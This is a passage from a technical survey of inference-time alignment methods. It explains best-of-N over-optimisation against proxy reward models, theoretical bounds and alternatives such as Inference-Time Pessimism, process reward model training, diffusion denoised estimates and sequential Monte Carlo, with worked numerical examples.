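The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2γ) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at N = 10, the gain would be gone by about N = 740. Larger proxies had a smaller γ and reached higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

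Later work refined these findings. Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence from the formula that Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound, so their distances may be too large where outputs repeat. The N at which quality peaks does not depend on that calculation. They also found no clean law for the effect of training data, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies. Its theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain from any selection method is then at most

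$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\pi M)\}},$$

where *K* is the divergence from the base model, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and π is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Since *K* is roughly log N − 1, the useful N grows roughly in proportion to the amount of preference data.

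The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*), and *N* up to 8,192. The peak gain grew approximately with the square root of log *M*, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. They are weaker evidence for the square root of log *M* over log *M* itself, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy.

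### Errors among the highest scores

Iyengar gives a formula that explains how success can fall. Sort the possible scores into groups from lowest to highest. Let $R_b$ be the probability that a random answer falls in group *b* or a lower one, and let $\eta_b$ be the share of correct answers within group *b*. Best-of-N returns an answer from group *b* when all N answers are in that group or lower and at least one is in the group itself, so its success rate is

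$$P_N=\sum_b\left(R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N\right)\eta_b.$$

As N grows, all the weight moves to the highest group, and success approaches the share of correct answers there. Suppose a base model's answers to one problem are distributed like this:

| Score | Answers per 1,000 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 57 | 0.07 |
| High | 190 | 140 | 0.74 |
| Very high | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

A single answer is correct 20% of the time. Best-of-N reaches 65% at N = 15 because it usually finds a high-scoring answer but seldom a very high-scoring one. Its success rate falls to 46% at N = 100 and approaches 30% as N grows further. Choosing at random among all answers that score high or very high would have a success rate approaching 72%.

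The usual measure of ranking accuracy barely reflects this problem. In the example, a random correct answer outranks a random wrong one with probability 0.82, counting ties as half. If all ten of the very high-scoring answers were correct, that probability would rise only to 0.83, but success at large N would approach 100% instead of 30%. A small pilot may also miss the problem, since a sample of 32 labelled answers has only a 28% chance of including any from the top group. This may help explain why Iyengar's pilot-based forecasts beat curve fitting for random choice among accepted answers but not for top-score selection.

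Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, so the highest scores go to answers that are much too long. Ordinary noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but the average gain never turns negative.

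### The limit for any selection method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a search can guarantee when the reward model is wrong by a known average amount. They measure the error by its mean square over the base model's answers to a prompt,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[(\hat r(x)-r^*(x))^2\right],$$

where *p* is the base model, $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $r^*$ is the true reward. They compare the search with a better model *q*, and measure how far the base model falls short of *q* by the coverage coefficient,

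$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

Suppose the base model is right 10% of the time, and *q* is the same model with its wrong answers removed. Each correct answer is ten times as likely under *q* as under the base model, so *C* is 10. A larger *C* means the base model produces *q*'s answers more rarely.

For any *C* of at least 16 and any method that selects from the base model's samples, there is a case where the method's average true reward is at least ε√C/4 below that of *q*. More computation cannot remove this shortfall, because the reward model lacks the information needed to do better. This is a worst-case result, so a particular task may be easier.

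For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N,$$

where *R* is the range of the true reward. The part with N in the denominator is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, which falls as N grows. The part with √N is the cost of over-optimisation, which rises.

If *C* = 10, ε = 0.01 and *R* = 1, and we drop constant factors, the two parts are 0.46 and 0.10 at N = 100, which total 0.56. The total is lowest near N = 440, at 0.31. At N = 10,000 it is 1.0, which guarantees nothing because rewards range from 0 to 1.

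The √N comes from rare, large errors. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on one in 10,000 answers, which are worthless but get a score of 1. Its mean squared error is 1/10,000, so ε is 0.01. But best-of-10,000 will draw at least one of these answers 63% of the time, and will return one if no good answer scores as high. In general, an error of size ε√N on a fraction 1/N of the answers adds only ε² to the mean squared error, and best-of-N is likely to draw an answer with that error.

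Choosing N carefully doesn't fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall of best-of-N is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ or worse for every N, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error, whereas the lower limit for any method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the error fell by a factor of 1,000, the best-of-N shortfall in such cases would fall by a factor of only about 100.

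Best-of-N does much better if no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely under *q* as under the base model. When answers are simply right or wrong, that number equals *C*, as in the example where every correct answer was exactly ten times as likely. A tighter bound then applies, which is about 0.08 at N = 46 with the same values. The weakness of best-of-N should therefore matter more for tasks with many degrees of quality than for those with a single correct answer.

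### Inference-Time Pessimism

Best-of-N relies on N both to find good answers and to limit over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues propose Inference-Time Pessimism, which separates the two jobs. It adds a penalty setting β that limits how strongly the search can favour high scores, so N can be as large as the compute budget allows. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
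2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights $w=\max\{0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average exactly 1 over the N answers.
3. Calculate the largest possible weight, $W=(R-\lambda)/\beta$.
4. Go through a new batch of N answers and accept each with probability *w*/*W*. Return the first one accepted, or one extra unfiltered answer if none is.

If five answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and β is 0.2, the weights average 1 when the amounts by which scores exceed the cutoff λ add up to 5 × 0.2 = 1. The top three scores sum to 2.4, so 2.4 − 3λ = 1 and λ is about 0.47. The two answers below the cutoff get no weight, and the other three get weights of 0.67, 1.67 and 2.67, or about 13%, 33% and 53% of the total. Best-of-five would always choose the answer that scored 1.0, while this method chooses it about half the time. If the five answers are typical of the base model, steps 3 and 4 produce these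 shares by accepting the top three answers with probabilities of 0.25, 0.625 and 1, in order of increasing score.

The weights come from an objective like the one behind the tilted distribution, but with a chi-squared penalty instead of the KL penalty. For a distribution with coverage coefficient *C*, this penalty is β(*C* − 1)/2. It makes the weights rise linearly with the score, whereas the tilt makes them rise exponentially. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.05, the linear rule can make an answer about 20 times as likely, while the exponential rule can make a rare answer up to e²⁰ (nearly half a billion) times as likely. The exponential rule can therefore put far more weight on a rare answer with a mistaken high score.

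Given enough samples, the shortfall of the new method is at most of the order of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt C+\beta C+\varepsilon^2/\beta,$$

which contains no N. Setting β to ε/√C makes the three parts equal and matches the limit for all methods up to a constant factor. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, each part is about 0.03 and the total is 0.09, less than a third of the lowest value of the general best-of-N bound. However, this β depends on ε and *C*, which the user rarely knows, so in practice someone has to tune it.

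Huang and colleagues tested Inference-Time Pessimism on GSM8K, MATH, and mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set. The table shows their results for the base model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models. Each cell lists the percentage gain in accuracy from Inference-Time Pessimism and then the gain from best-of-N at N = 8,192.

| Task | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
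| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Inference-Time Pessimism helped most clearly on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. Best-of-N improved accuracy at first but ended less accurate than the base model, while Inference-Time Pessimism kept a small gain. Best-of-N was slightly ahead in four of the twelve cells, and many of the other differences were within the margin of error.

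The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers picked its best β but not the best N for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in these experiments, with either higher accuracy or fewer samples. Block worked on both papers. In theory, the difference should be small here, since all three tasks have right-or-wrong answers. The experiments therefore support the new method mainly as protection against an N that is too large.

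### Win rate instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block question whether average true reward and squared error are the right measures. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, and for open-ended tasks such as dialogue they often judge the results by comparison too. Nobody observes a true numerical reward in these cases. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a random base-model answer, counting ties as half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error δ, the probability that it orders two random base-model answers wrongly, counting half an error if the answers tie under only one of the true reward and the reward model's score.

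A reward model can have a low pairwise error and a large squared error, or the reverse. If it outputs exactly double the true reward, its squared error is large, but it orders every pair correctly, so best-of-N still picks the best answer. If most answers are almost equally good, a little noise in the reward can scramble their order, making the pairwise error large while the squared error stays tiny.

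With these measures, the shortfall of best-of-N in win rate is at most of the order of

$$N\delta\log(1/\delta)+E_M,\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $E_M$ is the probability that the better model *q* gives to answers in excess of *M* times their probability under the base model. It is zero if *q* never makes an answer more than *M* times as likely. Sriraman and Block also prove that for every selection method there are cases where it can't improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore essentially optimal by win rate. It still over-optimises at large N, since Nδ grows even faster than √N.

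The two papers reach different conclusions because one measures loss in average reward and the other in win rate. Huang and colleagues' hardest cases involve rare answers with an exceptionally high true reward. Missing these answers lowers average reward a lot but win rate only a little, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. If the size of the reward matters, as with a molecule's measured binding strength or the damage from a very bad answer, average reward is the better measure. If the user only wants answers that people prefer more often, win rate is a reasonable goal. For right-or-wrong tasks, the two goals are equivalent, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

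Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that does not over-optimise as *N* grows. The program draws *N* answers, keeps the top *N/M* by score, and returns one of those at random. With *M* = 50, it returns the best answer when *N* = 50 and a random one of the best 100 when *N* = 5,000. Extra samples locate the top 2% more precisely but don't narrow the choice to a smaller fraction of answers. In the earlier example with three score groups, *M* = 5 would succeed about 72% of the time at large *N*, where best-of-*N* falls to 30%.

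The variant's shortfall in win rate is at most of the order of $E_M+M\delta+1/N$, so only a poor choice of *M* can cause over-optimisation. The paper proves that Inference-Time Pessimism can do far worse on win rate, but it includes no experiments. Because the variant still requires tuning *M*, Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever a large N is not a concern.

### Softer selection and a tuned N

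Soft best-of-N, the simple approximation to the tilted distribution described earlier, picks one of N answers at random with weights exp(r/β). A very small β turns it into ordinary best-of-N. For the five scores above and β = 0.2, the probabilities from lowest to highest score are 0.01, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 and 0.64. Keeping β fixed as N grows limits over-optimisation, but the user has to choose both N and β.

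Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, a version with one adjustable parameter, μ. It runs ordinary best-of-N with N equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence from the base model differs by at most 0.007 from that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. A user can therefore approximate different strengths of tilt by changing μ. Over-optimisation is still possible, because a large μ has the same effect as a large N.

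Another method, from Jinnai and colleagues (cited by Sriraman and Block), penalises unusual answers directly by adding a term that favours candidates similar to the rest of the batch. This should help when the reward model's worst errors are on unusual outputs, but it can hurt on hard problems, where a correct answer may be unusual. For verifiers that only accept or reject, Mukherjee and colleagues recommend rejection sampling when the output must stay close to the base model, and best-of-N when it may move further away.

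All these methods have a setting that controls how strongly the search optimises the reward, and the most direct way to choose it is to measure true quality on held-out data. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune does this by taking a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and finding the value of N, β or μ at which true quality peaks.

For best-of-N, one pool of labelled answers is enough to estimate the whole curve. Sort *P* answers from lowest to highest proxy score. The answer in position *i* is the highest in a random subset of *n* with probability

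$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{P}{n}.$$

Averaging true quality with these weights estimates the result of best-of-*n* for every *n* up to *P*. The estimate becomes unreliable as *n* approaches *P*, because it then depends on a few top-scoring answers. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the *n* the user plans to use.

Extending the curve beyond the data is also risky. The result of Khalaf and colleagues described earlier, that true quality has at most one turning point, is stated too generally. For best-of-N, it holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but it can fail otherwise. If the three-group example had a fourth group, making up one answer in 100,000, that scored higher than the rest and was always correct, success would peak near N = 15, fall to about 30%, and climb back towards 100% once N was well above 100,000.

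## Scoring unfinished outputs

Best-of-N and its variants score only finished outputs, so they generate even weak candidates in full. Dropping weak candidates early requires scoring outputs that are only partly written or denoised. That score has to reflect both the quality of the output so far and how the base model is likely to continue it.

### The value function

Write $x_{1:t}$ for the first *t* steps of an output, where a step may be one token or a whole line of reasoning. The value function is the average final tilt weight if the base model completes the output:

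$$V(x_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\exp(r(x)/\beta)\mid x_{1:t}\right].$$

For right-or-wrong tasks, the usual weight is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a partial output is then the probability that the base model will finish it correctly.

With exact values, a program can sample from the tilted distribution one step at a time. All the outputs that begin with $x_{1:t}$ have a total tilted probability of $p(x_{1:t})V(x_{1:t})/Z$. Dividing this by the same expression for the first *t* − 1 steps gives the probability of the next step:

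$$p_\beta(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})=p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\frac{V(x_{1:t})}{V(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a complete output cancels every intermediate value. The product is the base probability times exp(r(x)/β)/*Z*, where exp(r(x)/β) is the value of the finished output and *Z* is the value of the empty output.

In the earlier example with four outputs, suppose A and B share one first word and C and D share another. The base model picks the A/B word with probability 0.8 and the C/D word with probability 0.2. At β = 1, the value of the A/B word is (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.72)/0.8 = 1.64, and the value of the C/D word is (0.15 × 7.39 + 0.05 × 20.09)/0.2 = 10.56. Multiplying each value by its word's probability gives 1.32 and 2.11, so the sampler should choose the C/D word 62% of the time instead of 20%. The next step divides that share into 0.32 for C and 0.29 for D, as in the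 earlier table, so exact values also reproduce the reward's mistake about D.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that step-by-step selection needs a number of draws roughly proportional to the length of the output times the largest factor by which the tilt favours any single step. Accepting or rejecting whole outputs needs draws in proportion to the factor for the whole output, which can be exponentially larger.

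The exact values of unfinished outputs are usually impractical to compute because they average over every possible ending. Practical methods estimate them, and even small errors can build up over a long output.

### Completing the output several times

The most direct estimate comes from rollouts. The program lets the model complete the partial output several times, scores the endings and averages the weights. For a right-or-wrong task this is the share of completions that succeed. With a true success probability *q* and *K* completions, the standard error of the estimate is

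$$\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}.$$

For *q* = 0.3 and *K* = 8, the standard error is the square root of 0.21/8, or about 0.16, so a success probability of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from 0.15 or 0.45. Halving the error takes 32 completions. If a search compares this partial answer with one whose success probability is 0.5, using eight completions for each, the worse answer scores higher 14% of the time and ties another 14%.

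The noise can be much larger when the weights vary widely. If one ending in a hundred has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the true value is about 11. Eight completions will miss the rare ending 92% of the time and give an estimate of 1.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. In an example from *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), scoring one ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 completions. Most systems therefore run rollouts in advance, on problems with known answers, and use the results to train a model that can score a partial answer in a single pass.

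### Training a process reward model

Such a model is a process reward model. Its training labels can come from people or from rollouts.

The best-known human-labelled set is PRM800K, introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. To join the project, labellers had to agree with its reference labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test.

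To avoid that expense, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they had a 7-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution eight times. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model on hard labels and ranked 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B by their lowest step score. On 500 MATH problems, the top-ranked solution was correct 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for majority voting and 45.3% for a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

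Soft labels estimate the value function, whereas hard labels are closer to the definition of correctness in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. A correct step can still have a value near zero if the base model rarely solves the rest of the problem.

With eight completions, a step whose completions each succeed with probability 0.3 gets a positive hard label 94% of the time, and a step with probability 0.05 gets one 34% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that positive labels based on only a few successful completions are the least reliable.

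Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench and best-of-8. In ProcessBench, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
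|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| General model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The order reverses between the tests, although the differences in best-of-8 are small and all three models did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, which become more common as problems get harder. A scorer that detects the flaw ranks such a solution lower, which hurts its best-of-8 result because that test counts only final answers. A good best-of-8 result is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge unfinished work.

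How step scores are combined also matters. In the table, a solution's score is the product of its step scores, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But a model trained on rollouts predicts the final outcome at every step, so later scores already include the information in earlier ones. If its scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the best estimate of the probability of success is the last score, 0.9, rather than the product, 0.27. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better for rollout-trained models, while products or minimums worked better for the other two kinds.

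### Labels that depend on the completing model

A rollout label depends on both the partial solution and the model that completes it. A weak model may fail from a correct step, which makes the step look bad. A strong model may fix an earlier mistake, which makes the wrong step look good. Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels from four models with human labels and found both errors. Labels that marked the first mistake too early were concentrated on problems that the completing model rarely solved. With a capable Qwen model, labels that marked it too late were concentrated on problems that the model usually solved.

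Their correction divides the success rate from a step by the model's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. If a weak model solves a problem 40% of the time from the start and 30% of the time from some step, the corrected score is 0.75. A stronger model with rates of 80% and 60% gives the same score. Ding and colleagues also skip rollouts on solutions that already reach the right answer, and use soft labels for the last steps before the apparent error, because the true error often lies slightly earlier. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completing model, these changes raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. *Athena* (2025) takes a simpler approach and keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong completing model agree.

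In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the two errors separately. They started with 128,000 solutions, containing about a million steps, and eight completions per step. They then used a language model to find successful completions that had reached the answer by revising the step being scored, and stopped counting those as successes. This raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%.

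The second stage deals with the remaining noise, mainly correct steps with negative labels. The researchers trained a process reward model on the filtered labels, then compared its predictions with those labels. Wherever the two differed by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the prediction, and then they retrained the model. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

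| Training | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After removing self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The generator, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 72.7% when it answered each problem once, choosing the most likely token at each step, so selection with the plain rollout labels was worse than no selection. Majority voting reached 75.8%, almost the same as the final model. The training therefore undid most of the harm from noisy labels and made the model much better at locating errors, but it added little to final-answer accuracy. Relabelling is also risky because a confidently wrong model will overwrite correct labels. Xie and colleagues justify relabelling by saying that little noise remains after filtering, which is hard to reconcile with 69.3% agreement.

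Noise in rollout labels varies with the task. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), where the steps lead to a test case that reveals a bug, human checkers changed only 46 of 450 labels (10%).

The purpose of the score determines whether its dependence on the completing model is a fault. Xie and colleagues regard correctness as a property of the step itself, so they treat any such dependence as noise. The value function, however, is defined for a particular base model. If that same model makes the rollouts, it is accurate to give a high score to a mistake the model usually corrects and a low score to a correct step it cannot continue to a right answer. Rollouts from a different model estimate the wrong value. A user who needs sound reasoning as well as a right answer should still want the corrected labels.

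### General models as judges

The third option is to ask a general language model to judge whether each step is right. This needs no training data, and the user can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. But the judge usually writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which takes far more compute than one pass through a small scorer. Its verdict is also only an estimate of correctness, and doesn't directly measure how often the base model would complete the task.

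Accuracy varies widely between judges. Zhang and colleagues report ProcessBench F1 scores of 87.9 for the reasoning model o1-mini and 61.9 for GPT-4o. Their own 7-billion-parameter process reward model, trained only on solutions where a judge and rollouts agreed on the location of the first error, scored 73.5. It also beat majority voting in best-of-8, with 67.6% against 66.2%.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests newer judges on individual steps in the work of an agent that uses software tools. At each step, the scorer has to choose between a correct action and a plausible wrong one. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 73% and 75% accuracy. Process reward models trained for mathematics got between 51% and 53%, barely better than guessing. A specialised scorer with 4 billion parameters had the best average, 78.6%, at a much lower cost per call. But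 GPT-5 did better on three of the four task sets, and the specialised scorer's lead came entirely from the fourth, which had also supplied some of its training data. When the researchers used the scorers to guide best-of-8, those with accuracy below 50% often gave worse results than no search.

Judges are most dependable where a step has something definite to check. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the open model QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that looks up documents before it answers. On 50 examples, its labels agreed with the research team's labels 84% of the time. The researchers also measured its agreement with a frontier model using kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for document searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the models had to judge whether a thought added anything useful.

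### The denoised estimate in diffusion models

Diffusion models offer a cheaper route through the denoised estimate, the network's own prediction of the finished image. In the standard setup, the noisy image at step *t* is

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, ε is random noise and $a_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to almost 0 for pure noise. Tweedie's formula gives the average of all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, weighted by their probability:

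$$\hat x_0=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]=\frac{x_t+(1-a_t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of noisy images at step *t*, and the gradient points in the direction in which such images become more probable. The network supplies this gradient. If it predicts the noise as $\hat\epsilon$, the formula becomes

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

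The search can then score $\hat x_0$ and use exp(r(x̂₀)/β) in place of the value.

The weakness is that $\hat x_0$ is an average. Take an "image" with one pixel that is either black (−1) or white (+1), with equal probability. For this case the estimate works out as

$$\hat x_0=\tanh\left(\frac{\sqrt{a_t}\,x_t}{1-a_t}\right).$$

If the noisy pixel is 0.5 early in the process, when $a_t$ is 0.01, the estimate is 0.05, a mid-grey that no finished image contains. The same pixel value late in the process, when $a_t$ is 0.9, gives an estimate above 0.999. Similarly, if the prompt for a real image allows a cat on the left or the right, an early estimate may show a faint smear on each side.

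Scoring the average of the possible images is different from averaging their scores. Suppose an image has a single pixel that will finish as either 1 or −1, and the early estimate is an average close to 0. If the reward is the square of the pixel, both finished images score 1 but the early estimate scores 0.0025, so the search might drop a candidate that was certain to succeed. If the reward is 1 minus the square, both finished images score 0 and the early estimate scores almost 1, so the error can go in either direction. A learned reward model adds another error, because it was trained on sharp images and its scores may be unreliable for blurred early estimates. Both errors shrink as denoising proceeds, but by then the search has less influence on the final image.

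The network's prediction of the finished image is still blurry with a deterministic sampler. Each noisy state then leads to exactly one finished image, but the network still predicts the average of all the images that could have produced that state when noise was added.

The alternative is to train a reward directly on noisy states, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatSearch*, do for video. Video models usually work on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, and decoding it into frames is slow. A reward that reads the latent avoids both the decoding and the mismatch between blurred and sharp images. To make training data, Zhao and colleagues generate a video, score the finished frames for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, and save the noisy latents from along the way. The target for each saved latent is the final score multiplied by

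$$s_t=\tfrac12\left(1+\cos(z_t,z_0)\right),$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $z_0$ is the finished one and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. If the final score is 0.8 and the cosine is 0, the target is 0.4. A second part of the training objective compares pairs of latents and pushes the model to score the one with the better final video higher.

The scaling by similarity is a heuristic and does not estimate the value function. The sampler in LatSearch is deterministic, so the exact expected reward of a noisy latent is the score of the video it leads to, with no discount. Under the scaling, two latents that lead to equally good videos can have different targets. The pairwise comparisons partly offset this because they use the undiscounted scores, and a search that compares candidates at the same step depends mainly on their ranking.

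### Scores that come with a reliability

A single score doesn't distinguish a partial answer that succeeds exactly half the time from one that the scorer cannot assess. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM to output two numbers after each step. One is the predicted success probability μ, and the other is a concentration κ, which is higher when the prediction is more reliable. Together they define a beta distribution over the true success probability, with standard deviation

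$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For μ = 0.7, this is 0.20 if κ is 4 and 0.06 if κ is 50.

The training data record how many of 16 rollouts succeeded from each step. A standard process reward model is trained as if 5 successes out of 16 meant a true success probability of exactly 0.3125. BetaPRM is instead trained to assign a high probability to the observed count, which allows for the randomness of the rollouts. It is also penalized for a high κ when its μ is far from the observed share of successes.

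The researchers tested BetaPRM on four sets of visual reasoning questions, most of them mathematical. They used it to choose among 16 answers, scoring each by its average μ minus a penalty for each uncertain step. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying model.

Knowing how reliable the scores are can also save computation. In the adaptive version, the program generates a small batch of answers and stops if the leading answer's lowest plausible score is above the highest plausible score of every rival. Otherwise, it takes the most promising rival, cuts it at the first step that looks poor, or at the most uncertain step if none looks poor, and generates new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 answers, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate.

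Without the stopping rule, accuracy was no better than with 16 full answers and usually slightly worse. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that extra candidates give an imperfect scorer more chances to choose badly, which is the over-optimisation of best-of-N on a small scale. The learned κ also carries information that the score alone does not. When they ran the full procedure with a standard process reward model and used $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as its uncertainty, accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons and token use was higher in seven.

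BetaPRM's reliability covers only the model that generated the training rollouts. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou et al., 2026) splits a score's error into the scorer's own mistake and the error from using a different model in the search. Suppose the scorer predicts 0.8, the model that generated the rollouts would succeed 70% of the time, and the weaker model used in the search would succeed 50% of the time. The total error is 0.3, of which 0.1 comes from the scorer's mistake and 0.2 from the change of model.

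BayesianPRM has several prediction heads on one shared network. A second network, trained on rollouts held back from the main training, gives more weight to the heads it predicts will be accurate for the current partial answer. The method then shifts weight towards the lower predictions to counter the overestimates that come from rollouts by a stronger model. Unlike BetaPRM, it incorporates the uncertainty into a single conservative score.

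The average Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted and observed success) fell from 0.209 with a standard process reward model to 0.173. Best-of-16 accuracy on four sets of visual questions rose from 54.96% to 56.50%, compared with 54.32% for majority voting. Removing either kind of reweighting lowered accuracy on all four sets. The downward shift suits a search model weaker than the one used to produce the training labels, but it would move the scores in the wrong direction for a stronger one.

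In the same tests, BetaPRM had a Brier score of 0.225, worse than the standard model's, but chose better answers, with 55.65% accuracy. This is possible because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Accurate probabilities matter more when a search uses them to decide when to stop, or compares scores from different problems to divide a budget between them.

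## Resampling a population of partial texts

Scores for unfinished texts are estimates, and a program that writes a single text has no alternatives if a score is wrong. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) develops many partial texts, called particles, in parallel and repeatedly replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. The method, also called particle filtering, is much older than language models and has other uses, such as estimating a robot's position. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to make texts satisfy constraints, with a similar amount of computation to beam search, which keeps the top-scoring partial texts at each step.

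### The algorithm

The program starts with N empty texts of equal weight and repeats three steps until every text has ended:

1. Extend each particle by one step, drawn from a proposal distribution *g*. The simplest proposal is the base model itself.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the incremental weight given below.
3. Divide the weights by their sum. If they have become too uneven, draw N particles with replacement, using the weights as probabilities, and give all the copies equal weight.

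The incremental weight is

$$\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{g(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}\times\frac{\hat V(x_{1:t})}{\hat V(x_{1:t-1})},$$

where *p* is the base model and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of a partial text. The left-hand fraction corrects for the proposal and equals 1 when the base model makes the proposals. A particle whose score then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles its weight. Copies of the same particle differ from the next step onwards, because each continues with its own random draws.

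A step may add a single token or a longer piece of text. When generating Python programs, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) extends every particle by a full line, so that the algorithm compares texts at similar stages.

### When step scores change the answer

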